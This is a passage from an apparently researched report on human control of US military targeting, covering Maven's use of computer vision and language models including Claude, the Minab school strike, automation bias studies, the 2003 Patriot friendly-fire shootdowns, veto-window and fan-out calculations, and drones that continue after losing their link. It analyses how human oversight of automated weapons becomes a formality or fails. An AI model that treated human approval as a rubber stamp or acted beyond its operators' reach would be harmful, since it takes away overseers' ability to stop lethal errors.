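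The president can create the command under existing law, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The wider budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. As of October 2026, the Senate's provision had no counterpart in the House. The money to start Hegseth's version was to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reported on 25 October that the bill's passage was in doubt.

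## Human in the loop: a person approves each target

US practice is still to have a person approve each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in a March 2026 post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision software, quotes the post at its start. The work leading up to the decision has changed much more. Twenty years ago, people watched the video, compiled the evidence on a target and looked for a suitable weapon. Software now does much of all three, so the officer who approves an attack is often judging a case that software helped assemble.

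### A Predator or Reaper strike

A US crew first fired a missile from a Predator in combat in October 2001, in Afghanistan. The larger Reaper followed in 2007 and eventually replaced it. Both aircraft can hold a course on autopilot, but neither has any part in choosing what to attack.

A pilot and a sensor operator control a drone from a ground station, often in Nevada, and its video also goes to intelligence analysts and to the headquarters running the operation. If someone sees a possible target, staff at the headquarters compare the video with other intelligence, such as intercepted calls. They estimate how far the blast would reach and who is within that range, and a military lawyer advises whether the attack would be lawful. The officer with authority over the strike then approves or refuses it. When troops on the ground have asked for help, a controller who works with them gives the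 crew the target's position, has the crew read it back and clears them to fire.

The pilot releases the missile, and the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target for the missile to follow. The flight can take half a minute. If a child walks into view in that time, the sensor operator can move the laser and steer the missile onto open ground.

Even this much human attention does not guarantee a correct target. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a Reaper crew and analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, far more time than anyone would have in a large war. They believed the driver was preparing a bomb, but he worked for an American aid organisation and was loading water containers. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days later. The Air Force's inspector general attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias. People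 who already thought the car was a threat took each new stop as further evidence.

### From sensor to strike in Maven

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff were "leaving a lot of information on the floor". The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search this footage with software. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

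The project's best-known product, Maven Smart System, is a decision-support system that staff use through a map on a screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024. The division of work is roughly this:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
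|---|---|---|
| Sensor data in | Puts satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Chooses the sources and directs the sensors |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Target nomination | Helps to sort and rank the candidates | Decides whether an object is a lawful target and worth attacking |
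| Weapon pairing | Ranks the available aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel | Compares the options and picks one |
| Approval | Carries the request up the chain of command | Approves or refuses the attack |
| Strike | Passes on the order and shows video of the result | Fires the weapon and judges the damage |

For the launcher on a road, an analyst might see a yellow box around the truck, confirm the detection, and get a list of nearby units that could hit the truck. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems, copying each detection from one to the next. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

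CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The claim about speed is plausible, but the evidence on rigor and judgment is thinner, because CSIS relied heavily on Palantir's own documents and on Pentagon demonstrations, which show how the software is supposed to work. The people who recommended the Kabul strike had watched the car themselves, whereas an officer using Maven may see a label that someone else confirmed on a record that someone else wrote. A person is involved in each step, but most steps start from the results of the previous one, so a wrong identification early on can pass through all the later steps.

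### What language models add

Maven uses computer vision to find objects in pictures. It also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which work mainly with text. An analyst can ask a question in ordinary English and get an answer drawn from reports and detections. The models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time and propose courses of action, or outline plans for who should attack what and how. They also help with paperwork, such as finding the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

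An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's computer vision, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster. CSIS repeats the claim but gives no measurements to support either number.

Maven used Anthropic's model Claude during the 2026 Iran war. The Pentagon has since told its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over limits on its use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder reported in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". These accounts may differ partly in wording, because a point of interest becomes a target only when someone nominates it. But software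 that ranks a thousand points of interest strongly influences which ones a busy officer looks at.

Language models also change what the officer has to check. Anyone who knows what a launcher looks like can check the yellow box by looking at the picture inside it. If a language model's summary describes a building as a naval facility, the officer has to open the underlying records to find out how old they are.

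### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The usual evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go very well. Soldiers and programmers then improved the software in 90-day cycles. They practised finding possible targets, filtering out the unlawful ones, setting priorities and assigning the rest to firing units. The exercises started with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

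*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did it with about 20 people, while the cell in Iraq had more than 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, but CSIS places it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

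The figures of 20 and 2,000 are the numbers of people in each targeting cell. Probasco studied how the Army built the system and left out operational details because the military still uses it, so her comparison does not show how many targets each cell handled, how long each one took or how often the staff were wrong. The Iraq cell was also working in a real war, with civilians near its targets. The figure of 20 does not include the outside programmers, who came from at least 21 companies.

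The saving in staff is probably still large, because the older staff spent so much time moving data by hand. But a headcount doesn't show whether 20 people catch as many bad targets as 2,000 did. If the large staff caught some mistakes simply because many people handled each file, a small staff would lose that protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and 20 people working in parallel would each have 72 seconds per decision.

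### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to a Washington Post report that Fakti relayed, the US military used Anthropic's AI to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS puts the number at more than 1,000 and calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley put the total at 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. If the counts are comparable, the pace fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to about 330 a day over the next three.

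A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 approvals leave very little time for a single officer and a fair amount for a team:

| Who approves the 1,000 targets | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One officer, working all 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 officers in parallel, all working 24 hours | About 29 minutes |
| 20 officers in two 12-hour shifts | About 14 minutes |

The number of people who approved targets that day is not public. The time they had for each target also depends on how they shared the work. If 20 people worked around the clock but only four could give final approval, each of those four would have had under six minutes per target.

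All these figures count time from the start of the war, but work on many targets had begun long before. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes officials developing possible targets in Iran over several years and adding hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. If 20 people had spent 20 eight-hour days checking a list of 1,000 targets before the war, they would have had more than three hours for each one. The officer giving final approval would then mainly need to know whether anything had changed, and a few minutes might be enough.

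So 86 seconds is a worst case, for targets that a sensor finds on the day of the strike and one person has to approve. People have more time to review a target prepared in advance, but the intelligence may be out of date by the time of the strike.

### The Minab school strike

One target on the first day was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least two missiles hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy, killing at least 157 people, most of them children, according to *USIR260228a* (2026), a casualty record by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Other counts range from "more than 150" to 175.

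The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school was active on social media and had its own website.

The Pentagon has said little officially. An unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation in March. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor published any findings. The investigation was nearly complete by October, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported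 that officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections.

More detailed accounts therefore depend on officials who spoke anonymously, chiefly to Bloomberg. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays their account. The military had classified the site as an IRGC facility for years. In 2019, some analysts noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the classification did not change. Before the war, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets. The old entry went into Maven with the other candidates and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

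Some personnel at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm specialists by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review.

The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images that old would date from early 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The military's images may have been less clear, or one of the dates may be wrong.

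#### What part AI played

Accounts disagree about AI's role, at least in their headlines. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people who had reviewed outdated information. Bloomberg's sources partly blamed overreliance on Maven. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that public reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

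These claims can all be true. If the database wrongly listed a naval facility, software that read it would repeat the error even when working as designed, and so would a person. According to the officials, people relied too much on the software by assuming it checked for old intelligence, when apparently nobody had given it that task. Blaming only "AI" or only "human error" leaves out how people and software had divided the work.

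The Pentagon has not said who gave the final approval or what information that person saw. It is also not publicly known whether Maven gave the school a higher priority than an analyst would have, whether a language model handled the file, or whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new satellite photographs, which would probably have revealed the walls and the separate entrance.

Outdated databases caused similar errors before this kind of software existed. In May 1999, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such an error still listed the embassy at its old address. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI makes such errors more common, but better evidence that human approval does not prevent them when the approver sees the same wrong entry as everyone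 else.

Lack of time on the day is also a poor explanation for Minab, because the site had been in the files for years. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is not the same as a rush to respond to an attack. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission, whose findings are not binding, said US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Verification is part of the duty to take precautions, which applies whether a person or a program suggested the school.

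### How well people check machines

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error: omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission, when a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite better evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment with 80 students, who monitored gauges and other events in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it. The students were not targeting officers, and the stakes were low. But the officials'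 account of Minab describes an error of omission, with staff apparently taking the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was current.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment that was closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After making a first choice, participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers measured how often they switched.

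Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew more. Trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers said the adviser was also affected the results. For the military, this suggests that a short introduction to Maven could make officers less careful than no introduction. The participants were members of the public, though, and none was under pressure from a commander to answer.

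The Air Force compared professional battle managers with software in a series of trials known as DASH, held at a base near Las Vegas in 2025 and 2026. Both produced plans for problems such as how to attack a target with the aircraft available. After one trial, Major General Robert Claude said that software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had taken about 16 minutes to produce three, but that not all of the software's plans were workable. The Air Force later reported that 97 per cent of the best software's plans were valid, compared with 48 per cent of those from people, who took about 19 minutes.

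The later comparison somewhat favors the software, because it compares the best program with people in general. The DASH results also measure something different from the two experiments on automation bias. They show how fast software can write a plan and how often the plan is sound, but not how often a person who receives a bad plan notices. Noticing a bad plan gets harder as software improves, because someone who has seen 97 good plans in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

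### When approval becomes a formality

Michael Carey, who works on AI governance, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds is not exercising judgment. He calls this "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". His evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between operators and drones, and operators report more engagements than they can properly review. He proposes that commanders make their main decisions earlier, by choosing what a machine may attack and marking on a map where and when it may do so.

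Israel's Lavender system, a database that rated people in Gaza as likely militants, is the usual example of how brief approval can become when nobody sets a minimum time. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. There is no comparable public testimony about US officers using Maven, and the two systems do different jobs, since Lavender rated individuals and Maven mainly finds objects and sites.

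Carey's argument applies best to targets that appear during a battle. Most of the targets on the first-day list in Iran could have had hours of review, so if approval was a formality there, the cause was more likely the information the reviewers had than a lack of time.

The best reply from supporters of more automation is that it could prevent human errors. Several targeting experts made this case for better-connected data and more AI in Bloomberg's report on the April 2026 doctrine, which NDTV carried. Software could, for example, compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. At Minab there was plenty to find, including the school's website and a note by the military's own analysts. Palantir has reportedly already changed its software to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed.

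Suppose 10 targets on a list of 1,000 are wrongly classified. An automated check catches eight of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct ones, or about 50. Staff can then concentrate on about 58 doubtful targets instead of examining all 1,000. But the check has missed two wrong targets, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people will examine those two less carefully than they would have without the check.

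Software of this kind protects civilians only if a flag delays the attack until someone resolves it, and if someone is available to do so. At half an hour each, 58 flags would take one person 29 hours to resolve. Central Command's former team of ten civilian-harm specialists could have resolved them in about three hours, but the one specialist it had left could not have finished within the first day of the war.

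## Human on the loop: the machine acts unless a person stops it

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an anti-ship missile after detecting it, and several missiles may arrive together. Since the 1980s the US military has responded to this problem by letting some defensive weapons fire by themselves while a person watches. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have the longest record of this kind of control in US service, including two fatal accidents in 2003 that investigators examined closely.

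### From detection to firing

In their automatic modes, the three systems follow roughly the same sequence:

| Step | What the machine does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar picks up an object and starts a track | Check whether the track is real |
| Classification | The computer compares the object's speed, height and path with stored criteria | Correct the label, using outside information |
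| Threat ranking | The computer works out which object is most urgent and assigns a weapon | Change the order or rule a track out |
| Firing | The weapon fires once the track meets the criteria | Order it to hold fire, or abort some missiles in flight |

Phalanx is a radar-guided rotary cannon that the Navy has mounted on ships since 1980 as the last layer of their defences. A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, describes it as essentially a stand-alone weapon with automatic and manual modes. In manual mode the operator must order it to fire, while in automatic mode it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator tells it to hold. Phalanx does not check whether an aircraft is friendly, so the crew must do that. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, a distance that a missile flying at 300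 metres per second covers in a little over five seconds.

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and can track more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. In the usual sequence described by NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, an operator selects the weapon while the computer calculates when to fire and where the interceptor will meet the incoming missile. The crew can also enter "doctrine statements", which are rules for what Aegis does automatically when a tracked object meets certain conditions. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at such objects without waiting for approval, though the crew can still block a launch. The captain has already made the main decision by choosing which doctrines to activate against which expected threats, a practice Carey describes in his Lieber Institute article.

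Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defence system, entered service in 1984. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). An engineer told John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard. That system was built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or friendly jets to hit. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

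All three systems can therefore run with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on a setting.

### How long the veto lasts

The time an operator has to stop an engagement depends mainly on how far away the radar detects the missile and how fast the missile flies:

**Veto window = (detection range − last useful intercept range) ÷ missile speed − machine reaction time**

Suppose a ship detects a missile at 25 km and has to intercept it no closer than 5 km. The machine takes 10 seconds to track the missile, classify it and get an interceptor to the meeting point. These illustrative numbers do not describe any particular weapon.

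| Missile speed | Time to cover the 20 km | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 67 seconds | 57 seconds |
| 600 m/s | 33 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 1,000 m/s | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 2,000 m/s | 10 seconds | None |

The operator has to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and press something in the time available. If four of the slowest missiles arrive together, one operator has about 14 seconds for each. Detecting missiles 10 km farther away adds 33 seconds of warning if they fly at 300 m/s, but only 10 seconds if they fly at 1,000 m/s.

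Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require a window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. By the figures above, a missile faster than about 1,330 m/s would leave less time than that. The group would exempt time-critical defensive systems, so its rule would apply mostly where people already have more time. Five seconds is also very little time for an operator to find out something the screen does not show.

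### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found. As the second jet began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but received no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

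Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A descending jet that sent no IFF reply met these criteria. The board thought the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, a fault that might not have shown in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked it before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The battery's crew therefore had poor information about what else was in the air.

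The board also faulted the planning of the jet's route, the instructions to aircrew and the Patriot crew's training, which had focused on generic threats and included little on false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The crew had nonetheless followed their rules, and US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

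The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests that a person decided to fire. If so, the shooting down of the Tornado was a failure of human approval as much as of supervision, because the crew approved the machine's output with no other information to check it against.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could then process a target but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

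On 2 April, the Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor was a newer type that turns on its own seeker near the target, and its seeker locked onto a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

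Under the standby arrangement, an order to prepare became an order to fire because the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. The arrangement had appeared to be a safeguard that put a person back in the loop. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

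The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in the campaign, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop. This was lucky, because getting permission would often have taken too long.

#### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these interceptions as successes and one as a probable success. It also examined the two shootdowns and a third incident, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

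The board found three main shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share their tracks reliably, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine missiles, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

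Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft were 18 per cent of its 11 engagements but only about 0.005 per cent of the 41,000 sorties. Both percentages matter because a system that rarely mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles can still raise a large share of false alarms. Suppose a system makes that mistake on one friendly sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about four false alarms. If it also raised nine true ones, nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The system would be 99.99 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft, but an operator who trusted every alarm would still shoot down about four of them.

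The board recommended more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to support it. Later in the decade, however, the Air Force planned for less operator involvement.

### Why the operators failed as supervisors

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

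Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the accidents to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training and procedures did not address the problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot appeared to have done well against Iraqi Scuds, the Army's air-defence branch taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of drills, and the branch often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost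 some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air.

Crews therefore had little practice at doubting Patriot. In the Tornado shootdown, even a fully alert Patriot crew would still have seen a missile symbol and no IFF reply, with a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire in that situation.

Hawley doubts that better training would solve the whole problem. When a machine does the work, the operator gets less practice, follows the situation less closely and needs longer to step in. The cases that need intervention are also unusual, so they are hard to rehearse. He says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and argues that such a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In his experience, the official requirement of "positive human control" could mean little more than having "a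 warm body" at the console.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper and the accidents supported his warning. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticised the training and the trust in the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) connects the 2003 shootdowns with flaws beyond the crews, in how the military buys and develops software.

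The Army added checks before an engagement and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. But it did not make the training substantially longer, and as of 2017 Hawley still saw similar errors in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### One person, many vehicles

A Patriot crew watches over one battery. The Pentagon's newer plans would have one person supervise many drones, and researchers have a simple formula for how many that person can handle. They call the number fan-out:

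**Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on. If a drone can fly unattended for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can handle, is 100 ÷ 20 + 1, or six. After attending to one drone, the operator spends 20 seconds on each of the other five and returns to the first as its 100 seconds run out.

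The formula assumes that drones need help one at a time and that the operator notices immediately. If the operator takes another 20 seconds to notice, each drone takes up 40 seconds, and the result falls to 3.5, or three whole drones. Attacks also tend to come in bursts. Suppose all six drones find a target at the same time, and each allows 45 seconds for an objection before it fires. At 20 seconds per target, the operator can finish checking two. The other four attack without a completed review, even though six drones is within the calculated limit.

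Operators can avoid the limit by instructing a swarm as a group. DARPA tested this in its OFFSET programme, which aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 drones and ground robots in cities. In the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator with a virtual-reality headset commanded a swarm of 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones. The operator assigned tasks such as surrounding a building, and the vehicles worked out their own routes and roles.

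Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used wearable sensors to estimate the commander's workload in the OFFSET trials. The workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one person can direct more than 100 vehicles, but weak evidence about whether one person can veto lethal force, because the vehicles were unarmed and completing a mission is different from noticing that one drone out of 130 has chosen the wrong target. A few minutes of overload is also longer than every veto window calculated above.

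Test flights intended to help develop armed drones have used far fewer drones per person. In a 2025 Air Force exercise in Florida, the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyrie drones in a simulated air battle. That October, in an industry demonstration over Nevada, an F-22 pilot directed a single MQ-20 drone from a tablet. These pilots also had to fly their own aircraft. The public announcements included the number of drones per pilot but no figures for workload or how often pilots caught a drone's mistakes. The Air Force's DASH trials produced measurements of planning but not of supervision.

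The recent exercises show that the control links and software work with one or two drones per pilot. A better test of supervising lethal force would be to plant wrong targets among the right ones and count how many attacks on the wrong ones the operator stops in time. Testers could then add drones until performance drops, which would show how many drones one operator can supervise when their job is to veto attacks. That number is probably lower than the number of drones one operator can direct by giving orders.

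### When a veto is real

An abort button is of little use if the supervisor has no reason to press it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about as long to act as the 57 seconds in the slowest case above, but they lacked a second source of information, such as the IFF codes or a direct line to headquarters. A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion can do little except agree with it, and automation bias makes agreement even more likely.

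The US Navy had a similar lesson in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile downed a jet after its crew ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind its target. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the captain decided to fire, so the engagement was not automatic. But he and his crew lacked much of what a person supervising an automatic system would also need. The ship's IFF and its data link with other forces had been failing, and the people on watch did not know that IFF was down. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

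The Gettysburg case also shows how long people can take to stop an engagement. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that after word of the engagement reached the carrier group, its battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, even though a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us." That delay would be far too long with automatic weapons. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships.

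Operators need practice at overruling the machine, in drills that include false alarms often enough that they learn to treat its output as only one piece of evidence. They also need to know what the automation is doing at any moment, which the tactical director in the F/A-18 case apparently did not. Cowen and Williams recommend displays that warn the operator when automation is compensating for a fault, for example when an uncrewed boat raises its engine power because seaweed has fouled the propeller. Without a warning, the operator sees nothing wrong until the boat can no longer compensate.

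Finally, the order to stop has to reach the weapon. On a ship or in a Patriot battery, the operator sits close to the system and is wired to it, but an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, as in the launcher example. In 2018 tests of another DARPA programme, CODE, drones started under a mission commander's supervision and continued without live direction when communications failed. This helps drones finish a mission, but if a drone can still fire after losing contact, the commander can't veto the strike.

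A supervisor with enough time, independent information, relevant training, a manageable workload and a working link has a real veto. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. With ten more seconds, the tactical director still would not have known which mode his batteries were in, and a supervisor with perfect information cannot stop a drone if the order cannot reach it.

### Missile defence and attack on land

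Supervision suits missile defence better than attack on land, mainly because a ship's crew may die if approval to fire comes too late. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires near-autonomous operation because people approving each shot would fall behind. US policy likewise exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

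Missiles are also easier to describe to a computer than most targets on land, because an object flying at 1,000 m/s towards a warship is very unlikely to be harmless. The defended area is small, the crew can switch the automatic mode off when friendly aircraft return, and a whole team watches one ship. On land, the launcher from the earlier example may look much like a mobile crane, and a bus may stop beside it. Whether to attack then depends on who is nearby and how important the launcher is, and a computer can't work out either from the launcher's speed or course. Carey adds that an attacking swarm may cross a village, friendly positions and empty ground in a single flight, so the right settings can change from one block to the next.

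Air defence is not always so clear-cut. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made that decision, but an automatic mode with loose criteria could make the same mistake faster. Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles but was bad at telling friendly aircraft from threats. Small attack drones may make threats even harder to identify, since many fly slowly and some resemble harmless drones.

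Some attacks on land are urgent too. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than a mistaken strike. This is the best argument for a supervised weapon on land, but it applies much less to a launcher parked under trees than to one visibly preparing to fire. Delaying an attack on the parked launcher usually means losing an opportunity rather than lives, so the attack can generally wait for an officer's approval. If the officer cannot communicate with the drone, an operator with an abort button usually cannot either.

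## Full automation: weapons that choose targets after launch

A weapon far behind enemy lines may have no working link to its operator. It can still attack if people load its instructions before launch, including what to look for, where to look, when to stop and what to do if it finds nothing. The US military fielded two weapons of this kind late in the Cold War and cancelled several others. Interest has grown again since the war in Ukraine showed how often jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator.

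### How the search works

Suppose a commander wants to attack missile launchers in a valley beyond radio range. A searching munition would go through roughly these steps:

1. Target library: before launch, staff load a description of each approved type of target, such as its shape, heat or radar signal.
2. Limits: they enter the boundaries of the search area, often called a kill box, and the times when the search may start and must stop.
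3. Search: the munition flies to the box and follows a set pattern, such as parallel strips, so that its sensor covers the ground.
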